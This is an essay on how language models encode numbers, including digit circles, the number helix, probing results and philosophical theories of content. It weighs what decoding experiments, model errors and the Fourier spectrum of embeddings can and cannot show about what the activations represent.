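Asymmetric dependence already has trouble with things that are merely hard to tell apart. People once couldn't distinguish the minerals jadeite and nephrite, and called both "jade". If jadeite stopped causing the corresponding mental state, nephrite would stop too, and vice versa. The dependence is symmetric, so under the theory the state can mean neither "jadeite" nor "nephrite".

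With the last digit, the theory fails by allowing too many contents, whereas with jadeite and nephrite it allowed too few. Its second condition applies only to things that cause the state without being Xs. If X is "ends in 7", every odd number with remainder 2 on division by 5 is an X, so the condition can't rule out either reading.

A defender of Fodor might change the network instead of the number and ask what would happen if the network could no longer detect parity. The state would then stop tracking both the last digit and the combination of parity and the residue mod 5, so neither connection would turn out to be more basic. This kind of damage could show that the network builds the last digit out of two parts, but it would take a further argument to get from that fact about the vehicle to a conclusion about content.

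Probabilities can't separate the two descriptions either. Under one theory that Roche and Sober consider, a state's content is whatever makes the state most probable. Suppose the numbers from 0 to 99 are equally likely and each has its own activation. The activation for 37 has a probability of 1 if the number is 37, 1/10 if the number ends in 7, and 1/50 if the number is odd. Under this theory, "37" is therefore a better candidate for the content than "ends in 7", which is better than "odd". But "odd, with remainder 2 on division by 5" is logically equivalent to "ends in 7", so it also gives 1/10. Logically equivalent statements always have the same probability, so a theory that uses only probabilities can't separate them.

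The two descriptions may express the same content in different words, depending on what contents are. Chalmers describes two views of propositions, the contents of beliefs. On one, a proposition is a set of possible situations, so "it ends in 7" and "it is odd and leaves 2 when divided by 5" express the same proposition. On the other, a proposition is built out of concepts, so the two sentences express different propositions, because only the second contains the concept of being odd. Anyone who takes the second view of the helix needs evidence about its parts, such as a component for parity that some reader uses without using the rest of the digit.

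### Mistakes as evidence

Errors are more helpful when two readings coincide only on ordinary input. Gurnee and colleagues give an example in the "visual illusions" they constructed for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the line-breaking model. Some of the attention heads involved normally draw information from the previous line break to the current one. In git diffs, which record changes to computer code, these heads instead drew information from the string "@@". This string separates parts of the file, and a line count might sensibly restart there.

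The researchers then inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line. The model had given the correct line break a probability of 0.79, but the insertion disrupted this prediction, and the heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break. To find out whether any odd string would do the same, the researchers tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. The few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols and delimiters, and the disruption correlated with how much a string drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break. The illusion also worked when the prompt asked for a comparison of lengths.

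In most prose, "characters since the last line break" and "characters since the last line break or @@" give the same count. The second is the kind of disjunctive content that worried Fodor. If the model's state had that content, it would still be correct after "@@" was inserted. The main evidence against this is that the model got worse at its task, because the line still had to end at the same place and the model no longer predicted that it would. This is a reason, independent of what causes the state, to think that "@@" causes an error, like a horse mistaken for a cow on a dark night. Gurnee and colleagues suggest a similar interpretation, in which the model misapplies something it learned from code.

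The argument needs a standard of success, here correct prediction of the next token. It also leaves open which quantity went wrong. The researchers measured attention and predictions, and the affected heads connect one line break to the previous one, so the illusion may distort the model's estimate of line width rather than its count for the current line.

Errors can't directly separate logically equivalent readings, because an activation that misrepresents the last digit also misrepresents the pair of residues mod 2 and mod 5. The pattern of errors might still show how the network stores the digit. If it stores parity and the residue mod 5 separately, a fault in parity alone changes the last digit by 5, turning a correct answer of 42 into 47. An unusual number of answers with a last digit off by exactly 5 would favour separate storage. But a network that stores the digit as a single ten-valued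 variable could produce the same pattern if it placed digits that differ by 5 close together, so the researchers would also have to check how the digits are arranged.

### What theories of content offer interpretability

Chalmers sorts theories of content by two kinds of principle. On information principles, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. On use principles, it represents what the processing and behaviour it drives are directed at. Training a probe follows an information principle, and intervening on activations follows a use principle. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither kind is enough. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition, whereas use works better for these concepts but often leaves much about what a state represents undetermined.

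Numbers in a language model involve both, since the model has to recognize the token "37" and then do arithmetic with it. Looking at how the model uses a representation can rule out properties that make no difference later in the network, which may include primality. But it can't decide between two equivalent descriptions. The numbers that end in 7 are exactly the odd numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so any behaviour that fits one description also fits the other.

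Chalmers illustrates the two principles working together with a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers trained probes to read off which squares held black or white pieces. They then changed the activity for a black piece on one square into the activity for a white piece, and the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. That edit changes only one square, whereas replacing the activation for 37 with the one for 38 changes the size, parity and last digit all at once. The same experiment with whole numbers would therefore give much less evidence about which of these properties matters.

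Comparing models doesn't settle what they represent either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that a similarity in how two networks arrange their inputs doesn't show what either network represents. Wave-like number codes recur across model families, which is evidence that they are useful or easy to learn, but this recurrence is compatible with all the rival readings.

Williams and colleagues are more optimistic about what philosophy can contribute. They argue that theories of content can help researchers choose better experiments, and they cite Jacqueline Harding's criticism of Iterative Null Space Projection, which trains a probe for a property, deletes the direction the probe used, and repeats this until no probe of that kind succeeds. Harding argues that this method can't distinguish the proposed content from others confounded with it. For example, deleting every direction that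 predicts a number's last digit also deletes every direction that predicts its parity, because the digit determines the parity. If the model then fails at a task, it may have needed only the parity. A more informative experiment would delete parity alone and check that the residue mod 5 is still there.

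## What can be decoded from a model's number activations?

Researchers have decoded a number's decimal digits, exact value and approximate size from language models' activations, and have found traces of its spelling. Several present their results as correcting someone else's. Much of the disagreement arises because they trained their probes to predict different things and tested different numbers.

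### Mistakes that fall on single digits

Levy and Geva's case for decimal digits starts from the mistakes that Llama 3 8B makes in addition. They gave the model 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model added sizes along a line, a little noise would make its answers slightly too high or too low. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, often not the last one. When the right answer is 833, for example, the model is more likely to give 633 or 823 than 834. Llama 3 8B has a single token for every number up to 999, so these errors don't come from writing out the digits one at a time.

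Levy and Geva found a similar result when they asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit. The model was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units digit, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds. If it compared numbers by their positions on a line, it should have made the most errors on the units, because 121 is much closer to 122 than to 171.

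These errors are good evidence against a code that consists only of a line, but they don't favour separate digits over the helix. If the components of periods 2, 5 and 10 are correct for an answer but the period-100 component is off, the answer will have the right last digit and the wrong tens digit, so the error will be a multiple of 10.

Newer models make some errors that can't be explained if they represent each digit only as a whole. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small models, including Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B from 2026. Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of these cases the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one. A wrong digit picked at random would match in parity about 44% of the time, since four of the nine possible wrong digits do. One would expect this pattern if the model handled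 a digit's parity and its residue mod 5 separately.

The parity effect was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B (69.5%) and absent in Gemma 4 E2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Even in Qwen3.5-2B it was limited to the lower digits. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands places, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one, which looks more like noise in a carry. Bolton and colleagues examined only the models' answers, so the effect could come from how the models multiply rather than how they store numbers.

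### Reading digits from circles

Levy and Geva trained probes to look for digits in the activations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 for training and 200 for testing. Each decimal digit has its own probe, which takes two weighted sums of the activation's entries to get a point on a plane. Training moves this point towards the digit's place on a circle, so for 37 the units probe should give 252° and the tens probe 108°. They then convert the angles back into digits and combine them into a number.

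This method recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over layers 3 and above. Mistral, unlike Llama, has a separate token for each digit, so tokenization can't be the main reason the method works. Levy and Geva also edited the digits directly, with partial success.

When Levy and Geva tried the same method in other bases, accuracy was usually below 20%, although base 5 did better. In base 2000, every number below 2,000 is a single digit, so the probe has to recover the whole value from one circle, and it succeeded less than 1% of the time. They conclude that probes can recover the digits but not the value as a whole.

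The comparison between base 10 and base 2000 is uneven because base 2000 requires readings 200 times as precise. Neighbouring decimal digits are 36° apart, so a reading can be almost 18° off and still be closest to the right digit. In base 2000, neighbours are only 0.18° apart. Recovering all of a number's digits also recovers its value, so the failure in base 2000 shows only that the activations don't hold an accurate value on a single circle.

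The failure in other small bases is more informative. Base 9 tolerates slightly larger errors than base 10, yet it did far worse, so the activations have a decimal structure. The helix would produce the same result, because its waves have periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. These supply the last digit in base 5 (the residue mod 5) but not the last digit in base 9 (the residue mod 9).

The tens-digit probe also does not show that the model has a tens digit that changes in steps. After the best rotation, each number's angle on a smooth circle of period 100 is at most 16.2° from its angle on the tens-digit circle. This is within the 18° margin, so without noise the probe would decode the tens digit correctly from a smooth circle for every number from 0 to 99.

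The probe's errors could distinguish the two accounts better than its accuracy. On a smooth circle, numbers ending in 0 or 9 are less than 2° from the point where the reading changes to another tens digit, so with a little noise, most errors should occur on those numbers. If the activation is instead the same from 30 to 39, errors should be about equally common for every last digit.

Even so, a successful probe adds evidence beyond the peaks in a Fourier spectrum. Fu and colleagues found a strong period-10 wave in an LSTM, an older type of network, even though its activations hardly separate numbers by their last digit.

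### Approximate size and exact value

Levy and Geva compare their failed value probe with Zhu, Dai and Sui's *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024). Zhu and colleagues studied Mistral 7B and two sizes of LLaMA-2 on 9,000 addition problems, split equally among lengths from 2 to 10 digits. Because the numbers covered such a wide range, they trained their probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number instead of the number itself. "Linearly" in the title therefore describes the probe, which is a weighted sum, and not the scale on which the model stores numbers. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* treats these results as evidence for a linear scale and argues that they can be reconciled with its own logarithmic one, but there is less to reconcile than that suggests because the probes predicted logarithms.

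The predictions correlated strongly with the true logarithms, but in every layer fewer than half of them came within 1% of the true number. A strong correlation is also easy to get here, because in a sample with equal numbers of examples for every length from 2 to 10 digits, a probe that recovered only the length would have an R² of about 0.99. The probe on the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B came close to this, as it tended to give numbers of the same length the same prediction.

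Zhu and colleagues controlled for number length. For each addition problem, they drew a random number with as many digits as the two numbers in the problem and trained a probe to predict it. The activations could help predict only the length of this random number. Probes for the numbers actually in the problem did consistently better, so the activations contain information about more than length. By layer 10 of LLaMA-2-7B, these probes' predictions were close to the true values.

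Zhu and colleagues left open whether the models store numbers imprecisely or in a form that a linear probe can't read exactly. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that a different probe can recover exact values from the input embeddings of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. These models have one embedding vector for each number from 0 to 999.

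The probe used by Kadlčík and colleagues contains a fixed table that lists the values of many sine and cosine waves for each number. It learns to map both the embeddings and the table's rows into the same 100-dimensional space, then predicts the number whose row best matches the embedding. The researchers held a twentieth of the numbers out of training at a time and tested the probe on those, with all 1,000 numbers as possible answers.

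The probe was almost always right, and it did better than probes based on a line, a logarithmic curve or binary digits. Its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, so the probe depends on a real pattern in the embeddings and can't produce the answers by itself.

Exact values can be recovered from a model's number activations, despite claims to the contrary. A single line or circle is too imprecise, but several waves together can identify the number, just as a clock's hour hand gives the approximate time and its minute hand makes it exact. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* extended this result from embeddings to later layers, using sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Its wave-based probes were over 90% accurate in most cases and over 80% in all but two.

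In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on natural sentences also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on natural sentences. The probes trained on arithmetic may have learned something about arithmetic as well as about numbers.

Exact recovery doesn't show that the model encodes value instead of digits, since the number determines both. The probe also works on numbers it wasn't trained on, which is more useful because it means the waves describe a regular pattern across all the numbers rather than a list of separate cases.

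OLMo 2 32B is an exception because the wave-based probe did poorly on its embeddings, which have little of the usual pattern. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so it must distinguish the numbers somehow. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, since the information may be in a form the probe can't decode.

### Distances that follow a logarithm

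*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* measures how far apart the activations for different numbers are and tests which theory best predicts these distances. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with differences between the numbers' logarithms, but only 0.51 to 0.69 with ordinary differences. The logarithm also explained far more of the variation than the number of digits did. Interventions in the study suggest that the layers where the logarithmic pattern is clearest aren't the ones that most affect the model's answers.

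The study used 26 numbers: 1 to 10, then 15, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, then 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Every number above 10 except 15 ends in 0, and numbers ending in 0 all share one point on each of the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10. Above 10, those circles can therefore barely affect the distances in this sample, however large the circles are.

The study's control, the number of digits, doesn't fill this gap, because Levy and Geva's proposal concerns which digits a number has. For example, 37 and 82 both have two digits but have none in common. A fair test of the digit account would need many numbers that are close in size but have different digits, and others, such as 37 and 87, that share a last digit but differ in size.

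The study was designed to test for periodic patterns only if its main models fitted the distances badly. They fitted well, so that test wasn't run. The paper also notes that its method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth curves that compress large numbers. The results support a compressed scale over an even one, but they aren't evidence against the circles.

A different sample of numbers gives a different result, even in the same model. Cacioli used 13 values between 70 and 130, and the best correlation with logarithmic distance was only 0.44 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and between 0.14 and 0.34 in the other five models. One reason is the break at 100. Another is that the largest number is less than twice the smallest, so differences in size have less influence relative to everything else in the activations.

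### Traces of spelling

The digits "911" can stand for a quantity or for a telephone number, where size doesn't matter. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, studied how models handle this ambiguity. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance, one based on the difference between the numbers' logarithms and the other on edit distance, which is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. For example, the edit distance between 100 and 200 is 1.

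On average, logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, and edit distance alone explained about 21%. Together they explained 73%, which is less than the sum of the two because numbers of similar size often share their leading digits.

The balance between logarithmic distance and edit distance changed when Marjieh and colleagues wrote the numbers as they might appear in computer code. With "str(…)", which marks something as a string of characters, logarithmic distance explained 41% and edit distance 31%. With "int(…)", which marks a whole number, logarithmic distance explained 65% and edit distance 16%. The digits are the same in both prompts, so the surrounding text must affect how much each distance influences the ratings. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the context changes the activations for the numbers or how later layers use them.

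Spelling can also lead models to make wrong decisions. The researchers asked for a test tube with a concentration close to 785 parts per million and offered one with 685, which differs from 785 by only one digit, and one with 791, which is closer in value. In problems like this, Llama-3.1-8B chose the numerically more distant tube 37% of the time, and GPT-4o 0.02% of the time. With five-digit numbers, the error rates rose to 47% and 0.41%.

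Spelling is similar to a digit code but not identical. In edit distance, 37 is equally far from 38 and 32 because each requires one replacement, whereas on a circle of digits, 7 is next to 8 and opposite 2. Edit distance also allows digits to move, so turning 123 into 312 takes only two edits, although every place has a different digit.

Marjieh and colleagues also trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the similarity question. One probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the logarithmic distance between the two numbers, and another's correlated at 0.65 with their edit distance. These probes decode the relation between two numbers after the model has processed both. The edit-distance result shows that information about spelling reaches the end of the prompt, but not that the activation for a single number, or the helix in particular, contains it.

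### Why the results don't conflict

Probes trained on the same activations can successfully predict different properties of a number. Training a probe to predict one property, such as size or the last digit, gives weight to whatever varies with that property and ignores the rest. If the activation for 37 has a position on a line and positions on several circles, a size probe and a last-digit probe will both work, so one probe's success is not evidence against the other's.

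The precision of the probes also matters. An error of 2% is less than 1 for the number 37, but 18 for 900. A probe with errors of this size can estimate the size of 900 well without revealing whether the number is even. The same activation may encode the number's last digit in a circle that the size probe does not measure.

The choice of numbers then limits what researchers can find:

| Numbers in the test | What varies strongly | What the test can't show |
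|---|---|---|
| Levy and Geva: up to 2,000 | Every digit, as well as size | From overall accuracy, whether the tens digit changes in steps or smoothly |
| Zhu and colleagues: 2 to 10 digits long | Length and size | The last digit of a long number, which hardly affects its logarithm |
| *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*: 26 values, mostly round above 10 | Size and number of digits | How the units digit affects distances above 10 |
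| Cacioli: 13 values from 70 to 130 | Number of digits | Whether size follows a logarithm or an even scale, because the two nearly agree over this range |

Together, these studies establish that number activations contain approximate size, exact identity and a decimal structure. The studies also rule out some simple accounts, such as a single precise line. But they don't show which of these properties the activations represent, and a better probe for any one property wouldn't settle that.

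### Separating the number from the numeral

Decoding is more useful for choosing between two readings when researchers can change one proposed variable without changing the other. The clearest example is a number and its written numeral, because the same number can be written in different notations.

Levy and Geva took the digit probes they had trained on numerals in Llama 3 8B and applied them, without further training, to the words "zero" to "fifty". The probes did best at layer 14, where they got 35 of the 51 numbers right (68.6%). This is good evidence that numerals and number words lead to similar activations. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8 when it adds months, which supports the same conclusion because the prompt contains no numeral for August.

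But "thirty-seven" is still a decimal expression, with one word for the tens and another for the units. Success with number words shows that the code doesn't depend on the characters "3" and "7", but it leaves open whether the model represents a quantity or a pair of decimal digits. Other bases provide a stricter test. In base 4, for example, 37 is written as "211", which shares no digits with "37".

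Marjieh and colleagues repeated their similarity questions in bases 4 and 8 with three of the models. In Llama-3.1-70B, logarithmic distance explained 78% of the variation in base 10 but only 34% in base 4, while edit distance went from explaining 11% to 37%. Edit distance also overtook logarithmic distance in GPT-4o in base 4. If the models had fully converted the numerals into quantities, changing the base should have made little difference. But the data are the models' ratings rather than their activations, and a model might be able to convert an unfamiliar numeral when the question requires it.

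Cacioli replaced numerals with made-up words, such as "glorp", assigned to 17 places in an order. Once the order was explained in the prompt, the distances between the words' activations followed that order. In all six models, the extra distance at the step matching 9 to 10 was smaller than with real numerals. A model can therefore represent order without digits, but most of the extra distance at 10 seems to come from the way we write numbers.

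*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a number's size can be decoded across notations. It used questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. In Mistral 7B, one linear probe trained on both notations predicted the logarithms of both kinds of numeral with an R² above 0.998 and a typical error of 2.3%. For numerals in scientific papers, the typical error was 19%.

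The joint probe's success doesn't prove that the model has a single direction for size shared by both notations. An activation has thousands of entries, so a probe trained on both notations could combine one direction that works for decimals with another that works for scientific notation. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary decimals alone and tested it on scientific notation, R² fell to 0.56. When they trained on scientific notation and tested on decimals, it fell to 0.34.

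The poor transfer doesn't disprove it either. When a probe is trained on one notation, many directions can fit the training data equally well, and some of these may depend on details of that notation. A stronger test would be to train a probe on several notations and apply it to one left out of training.

The same study shows that a probe can recover the correct answer from a model's activations even when the model doesn't give that answer. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered only 50–70% of the mixed-notation comparisons correctly after seeing one worked example. Probes applied to activations at the end of the same questions, without the example, identified the larger number more than 90% of the time. Llama-2-7B always chose the number in the same position as the correct answer in the example, even though a probe identified the larger number from its activations 98%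 of the time.

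## Can the shape of the manifold show what it encodes?

A road map represents a region partly because the arrangement of points on the paper matches the arrangement of places on the ground. Some philosophers think internal states can represent things in a similar way. Williams and colleagues name Cummins, O'Brien and Opie, and Shea as defenders of such structural theories, and suggest interpretability researchers could use these theories instead of ones based on information. If a structural theory is right, the shape of the number helix is direct evidence about what it encodes.

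These theories start from a structural correspondence, which pairs each vehicle with something in the represented domain so that relations between vehicles match relations between the things paired with them. If f is the pairing, V is a relation between vehicles and H is the matching relation between things, then for any vehicles v and w, V(v, w) holds if and only if H(f(v), f(w)) holds. On a map, V could be "is to the left of" and H could be "is west of".

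The number helix fits this idea unusually well. Larger numbers lie further along the line, and numbers that share a last digit lie at the same angle on the period-10 circle. Addition also corresponds to movement on the helix. Adding 1 moves any number one step along the line and rotates it by 180°, 72°, 36° and 3.6° on the circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, respectively. Adding 5 moves a number to the opposite point on the circles of periods 2 and 10 and returns it to the same point on the circle of period 5.

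Someone who saw these points without the numbers they came from could reasonably guess that the points had to do with counting in tens. A structural theory also suggests that the helix encodes several variables at once, since the line matches a number's size and each circle matches one of its residues.

### Structure is easy to match

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the physical world. As Votsis explains in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Newman argued that the view is either trivial or false, because almost anything can have a given structure if we are free to choose the relations.

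We can number the activations for a hundred first names from 0 to 99 in any order. We can then say that one name "follows" another if its number is larger by 1, and that two names "match" if their numbers end in the same digit. These definitions give any hundred names the same structure as the whole numbers from 0 to 99 with their last digits.

Philosophers disagree about how much damage the objection does. Lutz (2017), in *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!*, distinguishes two ways of reading it. On the first, structural knowledge is only knowledge that some suitable relations exist, which amounts to a claim about how many things there are. On the second, it is knowledge of a particular structure, so we learn how things are related without learning which things they are, and this is far from trivial. Votsis also argues that Newman failed to show that structural claims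 are uninformative.

The helix isn't trivial despite this objection, because researchers used distance in activation space rather than a relation invented to suit the numbers. A hundred first names in random order would almost certainly not form a helix by that measure. The shuffling test by Kadlčík and colleagues supports this, since their exact-value probe stopped working when the embeddings were matched to the wrong numbers.

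Even if a structure is real, its shape may not show what its points represent. Ten evenly spaced points on a circle could represent the ten digits or ten positions of a dial. The points also look the same after the circle turns 36°, so the shape doesn't identify the point for 0. Researchers know which point represents 7 because the activations fall there when the model reads numbers that end in 7. This part of the interpretation relies on correlation with the input, as a probe does.

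Measuring distance in activation space also involves a choice. Later layers take weighted sums of an activation's entries, so they could compensate if a circle were stretched into an ellipse and, with little noise, recover the digit equally well from either shape. We therefore need a reason to think that ordinary distance, or any other relation a researcher can draw, affects what the network computes.

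### A correspondence that the system uses

Nicholas Shea replies that most structural correspondences are irrelevant to content. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, he argues that an isomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence that preserves relations, helps determine content only if the system uses it. Later processing has to respond systematically to the relation between the vehicles, and the matching relation in the world has to matter for what the system does.

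Shea illustrates this with the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. Each of its place cells fires when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate one another. When the rat rests, these cells fire in sequences that match routes through its surroundings. If the rat chooses a short route by choosing a short sequence, as current evidence suggests, it is using the connections between cells to stand in for the distances between places. The cells' masses might also happen to correspond to something in the rat's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to those masses.

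A code can be orderly without meeting this standard. Shea considers activity that rises steadily with some quantity. Later processes can respond to it systematically, which is useful, but the relation between two levels of activity does not itself represent anything. The number helix could be like this. Suppose later layers obtain the last digit of 37 from its angle and never use that angle's relation to other angles. The angle could still represent the digit, because it correlates with the digit and those layers use it, but the circle would be only a convenient way to arrange the digits.

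The circular structure can help determine content only if some reader uses it, perhaps by rotating one number's position through an angle set by another number. Artiga (2026) similarly defines structural representation as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence to accomplish a task, but doubts that the concept can play the theoretical role philosophers have recently given it. Even if Shea is right, a plot of the activations can't establish what they represent, because it doesn't show the readers. It can still make some interpretations more plausible than others, provided that the pattern in the plot is related to the proposed variable.

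### The same peaks in models and in word counts

Fu and colleagues found the familiar peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language-trained system they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, as well as models with other designs, such as Mamba. The peaks also appeared in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

The researchers then counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large collection of web text. The counts involve no network or learned vectors, yet they have the same three peaks, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

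A network that recorded only how common each number is would show the same peaks as a table of word counts from the text, and nobody would conclude that such a table represents parity. The network's activations would be evidence of frequency, a variable that the usual readings of the helix don't mention.

### What the height of a peak measures

A theorem by Fu and colleagues explains why a network can have a tall peak and still fail to sort its numbers. Take the embeddings e(n) of N numbers and sort the numbers into T classes by their residue mod T, where T divides N. Write μ_r for the average embedding in the class with residue r, and μ for the average of all N embeddings. The arrangement then has two kinds of spread:

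between = (1/T) × the sum of |μ_r − μ|² over the T classes

within = (1/N) × the sum of |e(n) − μ_r|² over the N numbers, where r is the residue of n

The spread between classes is how far apart the class averages are, and the spread within classes is how far numbers typically fall from the average of their own class.

Let Φ_T be the combined power of all the waves that repeat every T steps, including the harmonics. The researchers prove that Φ_T = N × between, and the earlier result about last digits is the case T = 10. The waves at all other frequencies, excluding the constant part, have a combined power of N × within. A tall peak therefore means that the class averages are far apart, but individual numbers may still be far from their class average.

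Their Theorem 1 shows that if Φ_T is zero, the class averages coincide and a linear probe can do no better than chance. But a large Φ_T doesn't guarantee that a probe will do much better. For any amount of power, some arrangement of embeddings has at least that much and still keeps every linear classifier as close to chance as one likes.

The claim about zero power is slightly too strong as they state it. Suppose three even numbers sit at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and three odd numbers at 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are 0, but a cut-off at 0 classifies four of the six correctly. The claim holds for a probe fitted by logistic regression, their main method, because the fitted weights are zero when the two averages are equal.

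Their proof for large Φ_T generalizes the formula from their last-digit example to e(n) = Ar + Bm, where r is the remainder when n is divided by T and m is the whole-number part of n/T. With T = 2 and A = 1, the number 7 has r = 1 and m = 3, so its position on the line is 1 + 3B. The table compares two values of B for the numbers 0 to 9.

| | B = 0.1 | B = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0, 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 |
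| Positions of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 1, 2.2, 3.4, 4.6, 5.8 |
| Average of the even numbers | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Average of the odd numbers | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Spread between classes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Period-2 power (Φ₂) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Spread within classes | 0.02 | 2.88 |
| Numbers that the best cut-off classifies correctly | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The two averages are always 1 apart, so the period-2 power is the same in both columns. With B = 0.1, a cut-off at 0.7 separates odd from even perfectly. With B = 1.2, odd and even numbers alternate along the line, and the best single cut-off, which counts everything above 0.5 as odd, classifies all five odd numbers correctly but only one even number, 0. The period-2 peak is still easy to see, because the power at the nearest other frequency is only about 1.0.

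When B = 1.2, a readout that could use nine cut-offs would still recover parity. The theorem covers only what a weighted sum can extract, but this limit matters here because most of what later layers do starts with weighted sums.

### Similar peaks, different contents

To see whether this happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same ten billion tokens of text. They scored linear probes with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for guessing:

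kappa = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A kappa of 0% is chance and 100% is perfect classification. Their transformer scored 96% at period 2 and 85% at period 10, or about 98% and 87% of numbers classified correctly. Gated DeltaNet, a newer design that processes text by repeatedly updating a memory, scored 95% and 78%. The LSTM stayed at chance for every residue, even though it had more period-10 power than the transformer.

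In one dimension, the powers of the waves determine the spread both between and within classes. In many dimensions, the power at each frequency is a total over all directions, so we can't tell from the spectrum whether the classes differ along directions in which numbers of the same class scatter widely.

The researchers put bounds on how much this can matter. Let λ be the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any single direction. Let w_max and w_min be the within-class variance in the widest and narrowest directions. Then:

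Φ_T / ((T − 1) × N × w_max) ≤ λ ≤ Φ_T / (N × w_min)

In the LSTM, w_max was 8,569 times w_min. For T = 10, this makes the upper bound about 77,000 times the lower one, so we can infer very little from the power about how well the best direction separates the classes. The actual ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer.

Adding residual connections to the LSTM, which produce the running sum in transformers, reduced w_max to 1,048 times w_min and raised kappa from chance to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10. Without these connections, the LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the word counts, and the researchers suggest that its embeddings capture little about numbers beyond how common they are. The peaks in the spectrum of the LSTM without residual connections are better read as reflecting how common a number is than as encoding its last digit.

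The opposite mismatch also occurs. Fu and colleagues probed the number embeddings of existing models and got a kappa of 99.8 for residues mod 3 in Llama-3-8B, although 3 isn't among the periods that stand out across models. In DeepSeek-V3, kappa was 84 for residues mod 7 and 92 for residues mod 9. A four-period helix has no component for any of these, so it may fit the most prominent part of the arrangement well and still omit variables that a linear probe could recover.

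### A helix for a quantity that doesn't repeat

The character-count curve raises a different problem for inferring content from shape. When Gurnee and colleagues plotted their 150 average activations along the first three principal components, the curve resembled a helix, and the next three components showed a more complicated twist. But a character count is not periodic. It rises from 1 until the line ends, and a count of 80 has no special relation to a count of 40 or 120.

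The researchers explain the curve as a compromise between representing counts precisely and using few dimensions. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A straight line would take only one, but neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart for the model to distinguish them despite noise. Spacing 150 counts that far apart along a line would make some activations much longer than others, and transformers repeatedly rescale activations to a standard length. A curve that bends through several dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct while all activations stay about the same length.

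This packing produces a characteristic pattern in the similarities between activations. The activation for a count of 40 is similar to those for 39 and 41, but as the counts move further apart, the similarity falls below zero, then rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing", a term from signal processing for the oscillation that follows a sharp pulse.

They reproduce it with a simple model of 150 arrows in 150 dimensions, one for each point around a circle. Each arrow points in nearly the same direction as its neighbours and is at right angles to the rest. The model then squeezes the arrows into five dimensions while preserving their similarities as well as possible. Because every point on the circle has the same relation to its neighbours, the best five dimensions consist of a constant, a sine and cosine that go around once, and a sine and cosine that go around twice.

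If each arrow was similar only to its closest neighbours, these waves have almost equal strength. The similarity between two arrows an angle θ apart on the circle is then roughly proportional to:

1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ

At θ = 0 this equals 5. It falls to 0 at 72°, reaches −1.25 at about 104°, returns to 0 at 144° and rises to 1 on the opposite side of the circle. On a circle of 150 counts, each arrow would therefore point slightly away from the arrows 44 counts from it and slightly towards the arrow 75 counts from it. Neither relation was present in the original 150 dimensions, so both come entirely from having fewer dimensions.

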